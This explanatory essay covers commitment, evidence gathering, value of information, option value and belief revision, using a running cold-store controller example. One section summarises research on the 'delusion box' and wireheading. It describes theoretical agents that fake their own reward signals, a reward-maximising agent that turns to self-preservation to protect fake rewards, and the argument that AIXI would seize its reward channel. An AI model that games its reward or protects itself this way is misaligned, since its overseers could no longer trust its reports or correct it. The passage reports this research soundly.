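People often commit to things they have good reason to think they won't manage. In *Belief and Difficult Action*, Marušić (2012) asks what people should believe when they make such commitments. One of his examples is a smoker who decides to quit. She throws away her cigarettes and tells her friends she won't smoke again. But she knows that most people who eventually quit needed several attempts, often as many as eight to ten, and she has no special reason to think she will do better. Another example is a couple who promise to stay together for life despite knowing the divorce rate.

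The difficulty comes from two principles that seem plausible. One is that people should not believe something if they have evidence that it is likely to be false. The other is that a decision is serious, and a promise sincere, only if the person making it believes that they will carry it out. The smoker seems unable to satisfy both. If she believes that she will quit, she believes against her evidence, and if she does not, it is unclear what she has decided. A belief can count as "likely" to be false here even when it is more probably true than not. Marušić thinks that someone with evidence of a 66% chance that a train will be on time would go against that evidence by believing outright that it will be.

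An evidentialist holds that evidence alone determines what people should believe. The evidentialist answer, as Marušić sets it out, is that the smoker should not believe that she will quit, and therefore should not make the decision. He has three objections:

- The answer rules out too much, including promises to care for ageing parents and decisions to learn Chinese.
- It gives no help to people who have already committed themselves. It may be foolish to walk into a minefield, but that does not mean that someone standing in one should walk out.
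- It lets a prediction settle a practical question. Whether to quit depends on the reasons for quitting, and the failure rate alone cannot decide it.

Marušić defends a pragmatist answer instead. If it is rational for the smoker to decide to quit, she should believe that she will, even against the evidence. Her doctor, who has the same evidence, should still think that she will probably fail. This is because the smoker can decide what she will do, while the doctor can only predict it. The answer applies only when an action is up to the person, which for Marušić means that she can fail only if she stops trying. Quitting smoking meets this definition, however hard it is, but winning a lottery does not.

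The philosopher David Velleman offers a way to keep the belief from going beyond the evidence by identifying an intention with a self-fulfilling belief. The smoker forms the intention by considering what she prefers, and the intention is then evidence that she will act. Marušić replies that wanting something very much need not be equally good evidence of succeeding at it. The reply is strong in this case because the smoker's evidence is about people who also intended to quit.

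The smoker could also intend to quit without believing that she will. Marušić objects that she would then have to express her state of mind by saying something like "I will quit, and I probably won't", which sounds irrational. He adds that if she expects to fail, she should prepare for failure rather than act as though success were certain.

However, "I will quit" can express a target as well as a forecast, and the smoker can keep the target while her forecast stays pessimistic. Suppose this attempt has a 0.1 chance of success, and she loses 5 by trying and gains 100 if she quits. The attempt gains her 5 on average, so trying is rational without any inflated belief. She can throw away her cigarettes because that improves her chances, and also plan what to do if she relapses. An inflated belief would hurt her in other decisions. If an insurer offered her a contract that paid her 10 if she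 never smoked again and charged her 50 if she did, she would sign it if she were sure of quitting, and lose 44 on average. If confidence itself raises her chance of success to 0.15, she may believe that her chance is 0.15, but no higher.

Promises are harder because other people rely on them. A bride who announces that she gives the marriage a 60% chance is being honest, but she is not saying what the ceremony calls for. Marušić would say that she is not making a sincere promise. On the alternative view, a sincere promise requires a firm commitment and no deception about the odds. This view departs from what many people think a promise conveys, but that seems a smaller problem than letting the value of keeping a promise determine how confident someone should be of keeping it.

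### When acting protects a false belief

Enforcing can also remove the evidence that it was unnecessary. For example, a controller may wrongly believe that the store will warm up every night unless it runs the emergency cooling. It runs the cooling, finds the store cold in the morning and concludes that the cooling worked. It cannot learn from these observations that it is wasting 30 a night.

Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026), in *Unintended Consequences*, give a formal account of how this happens. Their agent is unsure which causal model of the world is true, a causal model being a set of equations for how some variables depend on others. She acts by fixing the values of certain variables, sees some of the results and updates her beliefs about the models. A steady state is a combination of beliefs and an action that meets two conditions:

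- The action is the best one available given her beliefs, counting both its immediate payoff and the value of what she might learn from it.
- What she actually observes after taking the action leaves her beliefs unchanged.

She will therefore take the same action again. Nothing in the definition requires her beliefs to be true.

One example is the well-known story of a British governor in colonial India who offers a bounty for dead cobras. In the model, the snake population can be 0, 1 or 2. The governor loses 2 for each level of the population and another 1 if he has to pay hunters. He assumes that a bounty will make people hunt snakes and does not consider that they might breed them.

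| Choice | What the governor expects | What the choice actually brings |
|---|---|---|
| Offer a bounty | Population 0, payoff −1 | Population 2, payoff −5 |
| Offer no bounty | Population 1, payoff −2 | Population 1, payoff −2 |

The governor offers the bounty because a payoff of −1 is better than −2. People breed cobras to collect it, many of the snakes escape, and the governor sees a result that he had thought impossible. Ordinary conditionalisation fails here because it would require dividing by a probability of zero. Halpern and colleagues therefore give each agent a set of fallback beliefs for observations that its current beliefs rule out. The governor falls back on the true model, withdraws the bounty and reaches a steady state with a payoff of −2. He learns the truth partly because the example includes it in his fallback beliefs, and with different ones he could have adopted another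 false model.

The other example is an imaginary tribe, the Aition, who perform a ritual before dawn every day because they believe the sun will not rise otherwise. They expect a payoff of 9 if they perform it and 0 if they don't, so they perform it. The sun then rises as they predicted, which keeps their mistake hidden. Skipping the ritual once would refute the belief, but they are certain of it, so they see no value in the experiment. The governor reasons no better than the tribe, but the action that looked best to him happened to expose his mistake.

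A little doubt about the ritual could be enough to free the tribe from it. Suppose they would gain 10 a day if the sun rose without the ritual, a missed dawn would do no lasting harm, and they value each day's payoff at 99% of the previous day's. They should then skip the ritual once if they think the chance that it is unnecessary is more than about 8%.

Repeated experience does not guarantee that an agent will learn the truth either. Halpern and colleagues show that if each action has a fixed outcome and the true model is among those the agent initially considers, she will eventually reach a steady state, in which she may still hold false beliefs. When chance affects outcomes, her behaviour may never settle. In one example, an agent repeatedly chooses between left and right, each of which actually succeeds half the time. She believes that one succeeds 75% of the time and the other 50%, but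 does not know which. Whenever she keeps choosing right, her results look like those of the worse option, so she eventually switches to left. The same thing happens there, and she keeps switching forever.

Halpern and colleagues also consider an agent who suspects that her beliefs leave something out but cannot say what. She assigns each action a probability of producing a complete surprise and puts a value on being surprised. This makes her more willing to try unfamiliar actions, but mainly when the familiar ones have poor results, so it would give a tribe that is content with its sunrises little reason to experiment.

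### Changing the reading instead of the world

The governor and the tribe act on the things they care about, but an agent can also end an apparent clash by changing what its instruments show. The controller could press an ice pack against the thermometer until it reads "cold". The reading would then match the target, but the store would be as warm as before, and the expected loss would be about 70, including 1 for using the ice pack.

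A controller that takes account of the ice pack learns nothing from the new reading, because the thermometer would now read "cold" whatever the state of the store. The likelihood ratio is 1, and the probability of "warm" stays at 0.69. If the controller instead treats the reading as an ordinary one, the odds on "warm" fall from 9:4 back to 1:4, a probability of 0.2. It then leaves the cooling off and lets the food spoil. Anyone else who relies on the thermometer may make the same mistake.

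French police have investigated a suspected case of this kind. On April 15, 2026, a weather sensor at Charles de Gaulle Airport in Paris recorded an unusual jump in temperature. A Polymarket user who had bet $119 that the temperature in Paris would pass 64°F that day made a profit of $21,398, according to NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026). The analytics firm Bubblemaps found that no other station in the area had recorded the jump. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reported that the French weather service, Météo-France, filed a complaint of tampering after its technicians examined the data and inspected the station. Internet users suggested that someone had heated the sensor with a lighter or a battery-powered hairdryer, but in late April the police had not established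 what happened or who was responsible.

Armstrong said the words that people had bet on, but if somebody heated the sensor, the bet paid out for a temperature that Paris never reached. Polymarket has since switched to a sensor at another airport, but the incentive to tamper remains.

### The delusion box

Some agents would choose to chill the thermometer even if they fully understood what they were doing. Ring and Orseau explored this in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) with an imaginary device called the delusion box. The box sits between the world and the agent's senses and can replace any observation before the agent receives it. At each step, the agent chooses both an action in the world and a program for the box. At first, the box passes every observation through unchanged.

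Ring and Orseau considered four agents modelled on AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs every computable environment consistent with its experience. The four agents, which no real computer could run, differ mainly in what they maximise.

| Agent | What it maximises | Does it rely on the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | A reward signal that arrives with its observations | Yes |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal, as judged from its observations | Yes |
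| Prediction-seeking | The number of observations it predicts correctly | Yes |
| Knowledge-seeking | How many possible environments it can rule out | No |

The reinforcement-learning agent can program the box to report the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Let P be the probability it gives to the box existing, and r the average reward it would get by acting honestly in a world with a box. Its expected average reward is at least P if it uses the box, and at most P × r + (1 − P) if it doesn't, even if it would get a perfect reward in a world without one. The agent will therefore use the box if P is greater than 1/(2 − r), which is two-thirds when r is 0.5.

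The goal-seeking agent needs even less persuasion if the goal takes a long time to reach, because its reward for reaching the goal halves with every step of delay. If the real goal takes ten steps and a fake series of observations takes four, a probability above 1 in 64 is enough to persuade it. The prediction-seeking agent fills its senses with a simple, predictable sequence, because observations from the real world might surprise it. It is an extreme version of the forecaster who props the store door open, since it doesn't even need to change the world to be right.

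The knowledge-seeking agent, by contrast, has reason to avoid the box. It already knows what it told the box to show, so the output rules out very little. It can learn more from the world outside, which is more complex and which the box would block from view. Ring and Orseau argue informally, without a proof, that an ideal agent of this kind will not use the box consistently. This should only partly reassure the owner of a cold store, because an agent that cares only about knowledge has no reason to keep the food cold and might let it rot if it could learn more that way.

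A reinforcement-learning agent can fake its reward and still receive true information about everything else. Ring and Orseau then let the environment change the agent's code, which gave it something to lose. Under some simplifying assumptions, the ideal reinforcement-learning agent behaved exactly like an agent whose only aim was to survive, taking an interest in the world again only to protect its supply of fake rewards.

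The reference entry *Delusion Box* notes that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made a similar argument earlier. He held that AIXI would find ways to control its own reward channel, and so would not do what its users were trying to train it to do.

The computer scientist Bill Hibbard later proposed defining an agent's utility by the state of the world in its model instead of by its observations. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* describes this as the natural way to avoid the problem. The utility of such a controller would depend on the food's temperature, not the thermometer reading, so it would cool the store instead of chilling the thermometer. Hibbard acknowledges that the agent needs an accurate model, giving the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself trying to dry his hair. The model also has to include the agent's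 own instruments, or the controller cannot detect that a "cold" reading came from the ice pack. Defining utility by the state of the world does not correct a false model, so the Aition could care only about the sunrise and still perform every ritual.

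## Exploring for evidence

Exploring means acting to get evidence about whether an expectation, or the belief that conflicts with it, is right. An agent that cares about the food's temperature rather than the thermometer's reading still has to find out whether the food is warm. After one "warm" reading, for example, the controller could start cooling immediately or check a second thermometer first. Checking doesn't cool the food and may take time or money, so it is worth doing only if it is likely enough to lead to a better decision.

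### Epistemic actions

In cognitive science, an epistemic action is one that someone takes in order to learn something. The term comes from *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action* (Kirsh and Maglio, 1994), a study of people playing Tetris. In this video game, shapes fall one at a time down a narrow screen, and the player rotates and shifts each one to fit the shapes already at the bottom. Kirsh and Maglio call a move pragmatic if it brings the player physically closer to a goal, and epistemic if it uncovers information that is hidden or hard to work out mentally. Tetris suited their study because it leaves little time for wasted moves. A shape drops one square about every fifth of a second at the start of a game and about every tenth of a second later.

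Tetris players made moves that seemed wasted, such as shifting a shape to the left and then back. Kirsh and Maglio argue that what a player learns from such moves can be worth more than the time they take. Their program RoboTetris decides where a shape should go and then makes only the moves needed to put it there. It could not account for how people play, partly because people rotated shapes more than their final positions required. These extra moves do not seem to be beginners' mistakes, since Maglio and Kirsh found in *Epistemic Action Increases With Skill* that players later undid a larger proportion of their moves as they got better at the game.

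Kirsh and Maglio's category covers more than exploring. It includes putting a key in a shoe as a reminder and sorting nuts and bolts before assembling something, which make a task easier without testing any expectation. In Lorini and Castelfranchi's account of surprise, an agent may be actively checking an expectation when conflicting information arrives. MindRACES's *Research Themes*, a list of topics from a project on anticipation in which Castelfranchi's institute took part, calls this narrower activity epistemic control. The agent does it to find out whether an expected event or result has occurred. Reading a second thermometer is epistemic control, but scouting unfamiliar country for a campsite need not be, because the scout may have no particular expectation to check.

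Epistemic actions can also change the world. If the controller opens the store's door to look inside, it lets in warm air. *Emotions as pragmatic and epistemic actions* points out that such changes are not the goal of the action, and this separates exploring from enforcing. Loader (2012), in *The epistemic/pragmatic dichotomy*, objects that epistemic and pragmatic actions overlap so much that they may not both be types of action in the same sense.

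The two kinds of value overlap, but an agent can separate them by asking what an action would be worth if the agent could not observe the result. After the "warm" reading, starting the cooling lowers the expected loss by about 39 even if nobody checks the temperature again. Opening the door, however, helps only through what the controller learns. If the warm air does 4 worth of damage, a controller that could not see inside would be 4 worse off. A controller that can see inside will cool the store only if it is really warm, which lowers its expected loss from 30 to about 21, or about 25 with the damage included.

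### Good's theorem

The value of information is how much better an agent expects to do by deciding after it learns something than by deciding now. *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2018) says it is meant to measure how much the agent should be willing to pay for the information. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a proof that, under certain conditions, the value of free information is never negative. *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry* (Pettigrew, 2024) notes that the philosopher Janina Hosiasson had already proved this in 1931.

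The proof compares deciding now with deciding after learning exactly one of several possible pieces of evidence, E₁, E₂ and so on. EU(a) is the expected utility of option a given the agent's present beliefs, and EU(a | Eᵢ) is its expected utility after the agent learns Eᵢ.

1. Let a* be the best option on present beliefs. Deciding now is worth EU(a*).
2. EU(a*) is also the average of what a* would be worth after each piece of evidence, weighted by how probable that evidence is: EU(a*) = Σ P(Eᵢ) EU(a* | Eᵢ).
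3. After learning Eᵢ, the agent chooses the option that is then best, aᵢ. Because a* is still available, EU(aᵢ | Eᵢ) is at least EU(a* | Eᵢ).
4. Weighting both sides by P(Eᵢ) and adding them up gives Σ P(Eᵢ) EU(aᵢ | Eᵢ) ≥ EU(a*). The left-hand side is the value of learning first and deciding afterwards.

The inequality is strict if there is some chance that the evidence will make a* no longer the best option. Pettigrew concludes that it is always rational to accept free evidence, and irrational to refuse it when the agent thinks the evidence might make its original choice look worse than another.

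In the cold store before any reading, a* is leaving the store alone, with an expected loss of 20. This is the average of a loss of about 69 after a "warm" reading, which has a probability of 0.26, and about 2.7 after a "cold" one, which has a probability of 0.74. If the controller waits for the reading, it can start the cooling after "warm" and lose 30 instead of 69:

0.26 × 30 + 0.74 × 2.7 = 9.8

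One free reading is therefore worth 20 − 9.8 = 10.2.

Evidence does not always help, so the theorem is less obvious than it may look. A hundred such occasions produce twenty-six "warm" readings, of which eight are false. The controller wastes 30 on each false reading, or 240 in all. Cooling saves 70 on each of the other eighteen, or 1,260 in all. The net saving is 1,020, or 10.2 per occasion.

Pettigrew shows that evidence can mislead even if no instrument makes an error. Suppose someone thinks that sun, wind and rain are equally likely. Staying in is worth 8 to them whatever the weather, and going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain, which averages 7. They learn, correctly, that it is not raining. Going out is now worth 10 on average, so they go out, find that it is windy and get 6 instead of 8. Checking for rain was still a good idea because, before they knew the answer, it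 raised their expected value from 8 to about 9.3.

The proof depends on several assumptions:

- The agent maximises expected utility, both now and after it learns the evidence.
- It is certain that it will respond to the evidence by conditionalisation.
- The possible pieces of evidence partition the possibilities, meaning that exactly one of them is true in every possible case, and the agent learns the true one.
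- The evidence costs nothing, including time and attention.
- Neither learning the evidence nor choosing an option affects which state the world is in, and learning does not change the options or their payoffs.

In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni (2025) add technical conditions on the agent's starting probabilities and note that the guarantee can fail if any of the conditions is not met. An unreliable thermometer does not violate the third assumption, because the controller learns that the thermometer reads "warm", which is true even if the store is cold.

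### When another reading is worth having

The value of a reading depends on what the controller already believes. The figures below are for one more reading that is right 90% of the time and whose errors are independent of those in any earlier readings.

| Readings so far | Probability of "warm" | Expected loss if it decides now | Expected loss after one more reading | Value of that reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
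| None | 0.20 | 20 | 9.8 | 10.2 |
| "Warm" | 0.69 | 30 | 26.5 | 3.5 |
| "Cold" | 0.03 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 0 |
| "Warm", "warm" | 0.95 | 30 | 30 | 0 |

After one "warm" reading, the controller would start the cooling if it had to decide at once. A second thermometer has about a 65% chance of also reading "warm", in which case the controller still cools the store and loses 30. If the second thermometer reads "cold", the two readings cancel out and the probability of "warm" returns to 0.2. The controller then leaves the store alone, with an expected loss of 20. The expected loss with a second reading is therefore about 26.5, compared with 30 for cooling immediately, so the reading is worth up to about 3.5. If the thermometer costs more than that to consult, or if more than that much stock would spoil in the meantime, the controller should start the cooling immediately.

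Looking at the first thermometer again may not provide new evidence. If it is stuck on "warm", it will read "warm" again whether the store is warm or cold.

After a "cold" reading, one more reading is worth nothing, because even a "warm" result would only bring the probability back to 0.2, and the controller would still leave the store alone. A reading can't improve the outcome if every possible result leads to the same action. In this example, a single reading has value only when the probability of "warm" is between about 0.05 and 0.79. It is worth most, 16.8, at the break-even probability of 0.3, where the choice between actions is closest, and only 10 at 0.5, where the controller is least sure about the store.

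Several readings can be valuable together even if each has no value on its own. After one "cold" reading, two further "warm" readings would raise the probability to 0.69 and lead the controller to cool the store. The chance of this is only about 3%, but it gives the two readings a combined value of about 1.2. An agent that considers only one reading at a time can therefore stop taking readings too early.

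If each reading adds 2 to the loss, the best plan is to keep taking readings until there has been one more "cold" than "warm", or two more "warm" than "cold". The expected total loss is then about 10.6, compared with 11.8 if the controller always took exactly one reading.

A cost per reading can also make a rational agent appear biased. Psychologists have found that people give too much weight to early evidence, and Halpern, Pass and Seeman show that this can happen if each signal takes effort to absorb. After a while, another signal is worth less than the effort, so the agent ignores all later ones. Two agents with different starting beliefs can even reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence, although both correctly weigh every signal they absorb. Say that readings cost 2 each and would come in the order "cold", "warm", "warm". A controller that starts at 0.2 stops after the first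 and leaves the store alone. One that starts at 0.5 continues, reaches 0.9 after the third and starts the cooling.

Evidence that cannot affect a decision may still improve the agent's beliefs. Pettigrew describes a theorem, published by the philosopher Graham Oddie in 1997, that gathering evidence never lowers the expected accuracy of an agent's credences. For example, if cooling cost 120, the controller would never use it, but one reading would still reduce the expected squared error of its forecast from 0.16 to about 0.075. This matters if the forecast is itself the product, as for a weather service, or if someone may later need it for another decision.

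### Which source to consult

People often prefer sources that are likely to agree with them. Psychologists call this a form of confirmation bias and usually regard it as an error. Brody, Friston and colleagues (2026), in *The adaptive nature of confirmation bias*, argue that an agent trying to minimise its chance of being wrong should do something similar.

Their example is a reader who wants to know how current affairs will affect energy prices and can choose between newspapers with different editorial biases. In a simple version, prices will either rise or not, and each newspaper predicts one or the other. An angle, θ, represents a newspaper's bias, and each hypothesis also has an angle, θ₁ for "no rise" and θ₂ for "rise". If hypothesis k is true, the newspaper predicts a rise with probability:

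b_k = cos²((θ − θ_k) / 2)

Let p be the reader's probability that prices will rise. If the reader adopts whatever the newspaper predicts, the chance of error is:

p(1 − b₂) + (1 − p)b₁

The first part is the chance of missing a real rise, and the second is the chance of expecting a rise that does not come. If no prediction would change the reader's mind, the chance of error is the smaller of p and 1 − p. The figures below are calculated from these formulas for a reader with p = 0.7, using the 45-degree angle between the hypotheses in Brody and colleagues' main example.

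| Newspaper | Predicts a rise if prices will rise | Predicts a rise if they won't | Reader's chance of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 30% |
| Neutral | 69% | 31% | 30% |
| Best choice, biased towards "rise" | 96% | 68% | 23% |

The neutral newspaper is useless to this reader because even if it predicts no rise, p falls only to 0.51, and the reader still thinks a rise is more likely. The biased newspaper predicts a rise most of the time, whether or not one is coming, so that prediction is weak evidence. But if it predicts no rise, p falls to about 0.23 and the reader now thinks no rise is more likely, so the biased newspaper is the better choice. As p approaches 1, the best source becomes more biased toward predicting a rise, while a reader with p = 0.5 should choose a neutral one.

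This does not justify choosing a newspaper biased toward one's own view and then dismissing its predictions when they contradict that view. The reader also needs to know how biased the newspaper is. A reader who thought it was neutral would give too much weight to its predictions of a rise.

Brody and colleagues go on to consider a reader who chooses the best source again after each prediction. If δ is the angle between the hypotheses, the chance of error after n predictions is:

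½ [1 − √(1 − 4p(1 − p) cos²ⁿ(δ/2))]

The reader's belief at that point depends only on the starting probability, the number of predictions and the latest one, so the reader doesn't need to remember the others. The chance of error also falls exponentially, in this example by about 15% per prediction in the long run. Brody and colleagues contrast this with the very slow improvement from a single fixed source, but the error falls exponentially there too. With the neutral newspaper it would fall by about 8% per prediction, so the reader would need roughly twice as many predictions to reach the same accuracy.

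The model makes some strong assumptions. It uses quantum probability, in which different sources need not have a joint probability distribution, so the order in which someone reads two newspapers can change their final belief. The biased newspaper's advantage in the table does not depend on this, because calculating it requires only Bayes' rule and the two rates at which the newspaper predicts a rise. The model also treats both errors as equally bad. In the cold store they are not, so a source is useful there only if it could move the probability of "warm" across 0.3, rather than 0.5.

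Brody and colleagues also assume that the reader can choose a source with any degree of bias. If only a few sources are available, minimising error and maximising information can lead to different choices. In one of their examples, where p = 0.7, the reader has two newspapers. One is strongly biased towards "rise" and reduces the chance of error to 27%. The other is biased the opposite way and provides nearly twice as much information about prices, but leaves the chance of error at 30% because nothing it could print would change the reader's mind.

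Finally, the argument holds only if no source intends to deceive. Brody and colleagues warn that someone who wants to mislead people can exploit their preference for sources they agree with.

### Exploring and exploiting

An agent that faces the same kind of decision repeatedly can reuse what it learns. It then has to balance exploring against exploiting (choosing whatever looks best given its present beliefs), because the action it would learn the most from may not have the best immediate result.

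For example, the cold store has an old backup unit that saves the stock in 60% of emergencies and a new one that either always works or never does. The controller thinks there is a 0.3 chance that the new unit works. If the stock is worth 100 and both units cost the same to run, the expected loss in the next emergency is 40 with the old unit and 70 with the new one, so trying the new unit adds 30 to the expected loss. If it works, the controller can keep using it and save an average of 40 in each later emergency. Before the trial, the expected saving is 0.3 × 40 = 12 per later emergency, so the trial is worthwhile only if the controller expects at least three of them.

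An agent should usually explore early, while it still has time to use what it learns. *Action perception as hypothesis testing* describes simulations of active inference in which agents look for a reward in a maze. Agents that don't know where the reward is first search for a cue to its location, then go to the reward.

The two aims do not always compete, since one action, such as running the cooling briefly, can serve both. An agent may also learn from evidence it didn't seek, without giving anything up to get it.

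### The value of computation

Good's theorem assumes an agent that instantly knows everything that follows from its evidence, so only new facts can help it. Real people and programs have limited time and memory, so they may also benefit from working out the consequences of what they already know.

Halpern, Pass and Seeman model such an agent as choosing an algorithm instead of an action and being charged for the resources the algorithm uses. In one example, someone wins $1,000 for correctly stating whether a number is prime, loses $1,000 for a wrong answer and gets $1 for passing. They have all the evidence as soon as they see the number, but if it is large, they may do best to pass. A quick method that was right 60% of the time would earn $200 on average, which is $199 more than passing, so it would be worth using if running it cost less than $199. A method that was always right could be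 a worse choice if it took long enough.

This approach can also assign value to information when the standard calculation assigns none. In another of their examples, a safe with a 40-digit binary combination holds a secret number between 1 and 1,000, worth $1,000,000 to anyone who learns it. After the agent learns the first 20 digits of the combination, each possible secret number still has a 0.001 chance of being the right one, so the standard calculation gives those digits no value. But they reduce the number of possible combinations from about a trillion to about a million. For an agent with time to try a million combinations but not a trillion, those digits are worth nearly as much as the secret.

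Reflection can also help an agent that is unsure what it wants. London and Mohseni give the example of an arborist and a baker who both claim a rare orange. Each assumes that any share for the other is a loss, until they think more carefully and realise that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind. London and Mohseni prove that, under broad conditions, an agent should expect to gain from refining its values. The reasoning resembles Good's. If an option turns out to have two versions that differ in value, the agent can pick the better one, which is worth more than the average of the two.

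Similarly, the owner might need only the meat to be kept cold, and cooling one section could cost 10 instead of 30. The controller would gain 20 by discovering this, as long as the meat did not spoil in the meantime.

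## Waiting and adapting

An agent that waits avoids the effort of acting and searching, but it bears any damage that happens in the meantime. "Waiting" can mean letting the world return to its expected state, letting evidence arrive, or suspending judgement.

The cold store may return to its expected state without help. If someone left the door open during a delivery, the ordinary refrigeration will bring the temperature back down. After one "warm" reading, leaving the store alone has an expected loss of about 69, assuming that a warm store stays warm. If a warm store has a chance r of recovering before the food spoils, the expected loss is 69 × (1 − r), which is less than the loss of 30 from cooling when r is above about 0.57. This reason for waiting does not depend on learning anything, so even a controller that was certain the store was warm should leave it alone if r were above 0.7.

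By contrast, a controller that waits for evidence expects to make a better decision later. For example, a second thermometer might report automatically every hour, so the controller can get its reading without paying for it.

Suspending judgement means neither believing nor disbelieving a claim. It concerns belief, so it doesn't settle what to do. At a probability of 0.4, the controller might reasonably decline to record the store as either warm or cold, but it should still start the cooling.

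### Option value

Option value is the worth of keeping a choice open before an irreversible step. The idea goes back to *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974), which deals with activities whose environmental costs are uncertain. Environmental economists call it quasi-option value because they already used "option value" for something else.

Fisher and Hanemann (1985) explain it in *Quasi-Option Value* with a two-period model. Suppose that clearing a forest for farming brings a gain of 10 in the first period. In the second period, the cleared land will turn out to be worth either 100 more than the forest or 60 less, with equal probability. Nobody can restore the forest once it is gone.

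| Plan | Average gain compared with keeping the forest |
|---|---|
| Clear now | 10 + 50 − 30 = 30 |
| Clear in the second period, having learned nothing | 50 − 30 = 20 |
| Wait, learn what the land is worth, and clear only if it is worth more than the forest | 50 |

A planner who ignores the possibility of learning compares 30 for clearing the forest now with 20 for waiting, and clears it. If research will reveal the land's value before the second period, waiting is worth 50 and is the better plan. The quasi-option value is 30, the difference between 50 and 20. Fisher and Hanemann describe it as a tax on clearing now that would lead the planner to the right choice. It corrects for leaving out later information, so a planner who has already counted that information should not add the quasi-option value as well.

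Waiting is not always best, even when it has a positive option value. If clearing the forest brought 40 in the first period, clearing now would be worth 60, and the planner should do it even though it is irreversible. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of guidance on cost-benefit analysis, notes that waiting gains nothing when it cannot resolve ignorance. The forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* adds that delay often reduces the benefits of an action and sometimes misses the opportunity altogether.

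Estimates of how much option value matters vary widely. The OECD chapter describes a 2002 study of Costa Rican forests in which option value justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth. In a small survey about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa, however, the cost of committing now instead of learning for another year exceeded 75% of the average amount people would pay for the improvement.

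### How long to wait

The controller faces a similar choice after its first "warm" reading, since it cannot recover the 30 it spends on cooling. Suppose one more independent reading will arrive free after a delay. If the store is warm, the delay costs d in spoiled food, whatever the controller does afterwards.

The second reading is worth about 3.5, and waiting for it loses 0.69 × d on average, so waiting beats cooling at once when d is below 5. The controller might also be able to get the same reading immediately with a probe, at a loss of 2. Waiting beats the probe when 0.69 × d is less than 2, which means d is below about 2.9.

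| Cost of the delay if the store is warm | Cool at once | Use the probe | Wait for the free reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 28.5 | **27.2** |
| 4 | 30 | **28.5** | 29.3 |
| 6 | 30 | **28.5** | 30.7 |

The lowest expected losses are in bold. An agent that is less sure the store is warm can wait longer and still do better than by cooling at once. At a probability of 0.5, the reading lowers the expected loss by 10 and the delay raises it by half of d, so waiting is better than cooling at once for any d below 20.

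The OECD chapter points out that climate policy involves two irreversibilities, because nobody can recover money spent on cutting emissions or easily undo the warming that happens during a delay. The cold store has both on a smaller scale, in the money spent on cooling and the food that spoils.

When readings keep coming, the controller also needs a stopping rule to determine when it has seen enough. The best-known is the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald introduced in the 1940s. As the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sequential probability ratio test* explains, the user chooses two thresholds and calculates the likelihood ratio of all the evidence after each observation. The user accepts one hypothesis if the ratio reaches the upper threshold, accepts the other if it reaches the lower threshold, and takes another observation if it is between the two.

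The controller's plan for readings that cost 2 each is a test of this kind, with thresholds of 1/9 (one more "cold" reading than "warm") and 81 (two more "warm" than "cold"). It leaves a warm store uncooled about 11% of the time and cools a cold one about 1% of the time. It needs about 1.4 readings on average, while a controller that fixed the number of readings in advance would need four to make both errors at least as rare.

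Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other test with error rates at least as low as those of the sequential probability ratio test needs fewer observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, the test in many cases needs at least 50% fewer observations than one with a fixed number. The guarantee covers only the two hypotheses being compared. If the truth lies between them, the test can take longer than one with a fixed number of observations.

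### Revision and update

An agent that waits often ends up revising its forecast. If the second reading is also "warm", the controller should replace its forecast of "store: cold" with "store: warm" while keeping its target. The old forecast could have failed either because the store was warm all day or because it was cold until an hour ago and then warmed.

Computer scientists distinguish belief revision, which corrects a mistake about a world that has not changed, from belief update, which records a change in the world. *A glance at revision and updating in knowledge bases* (Sombé, 1994) calls them "belief change" and "world change". The same reading requires a different response in each case. If the store has been warm since last night, the controller should correct this morning's records and warn anyone who received food from it. If the store warmed up an hour ago, those records are right,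 and somebody should check the door.

Revision and update can also lead to different conclusions about other things. Suppose a controller looks after two stores, A and B, and knows that exactly one is warm. It then learns that A is warm.

| What the controller thought possible | Revision: A was warm all along | Update: A is warm after a possible change |
|---|---|---|
| A warm, B cold | Still possible | A warm, B cold |
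| A cold, B warm | Ruled out | A warm, B warm |
| Conclusion about B | Cold | Warm or cold |

A controller that revises when it should have updated may leave the food in B to spoil.

Friedman and Halpern's *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems Part II* shows that one method can produce both revision and update. The agent ranks complete histories of the world by how plausible it finds them. As observations arrive, it discards the histories they rule out and believes whatever is true in the most plausible ones left. This is conditionalisation with a ranking in place of probabilities. For revision, the agent assumes that the facts it is reasoning about do not change. For update, it allows any sequence of changes but prefers histories in which unusual events happen as late as possible.

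That preference can produce strange explanations. In one of Friedman and Halpern's examples, a woman parks her car with a full tank and goes indoors. She comes out to find the car where she left it, then notices that the tank is no longer full. Her husband has a key, so he may well have borrowed the car. But if she follows the update rule, she will conclude that the fuel vanished after she came back outside, because this puts the first unusual event later. She won't revise her beliefs about the time she was indoors, even though the fuel gauge is evidence about it. Friedman and Halpern conclude that update is safe only if the agent always receives enough information to work out what changed.

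They also show that much of the difference between revision and update comes from how an agent describes the world. "The store is cold" can be true in the morning and false at noon, but "the store is cold at noon" is permanently true or false. A controller that timestamps every entry can use revision methods in a changing world and correct its beliefs about the past as well as the present.

Suppose the thermometer showed "cold" at 8 a.m. and shows "warm" at noon. The controller began with a probability of 0.2 that the store was warm at 8 a.m. It assigns a probability of 0.1 to a cold store warming up by noon and assumes that a warm one stays warm.

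| History | Probability before the readings | Chance of "cold" then "warm" | Probability after the readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm all morning | 0.20 | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Cold at 8 a.m., warm by noon | 0.08 | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 0.44 |
| Cold all morning | 0.72 | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | 0.44 |

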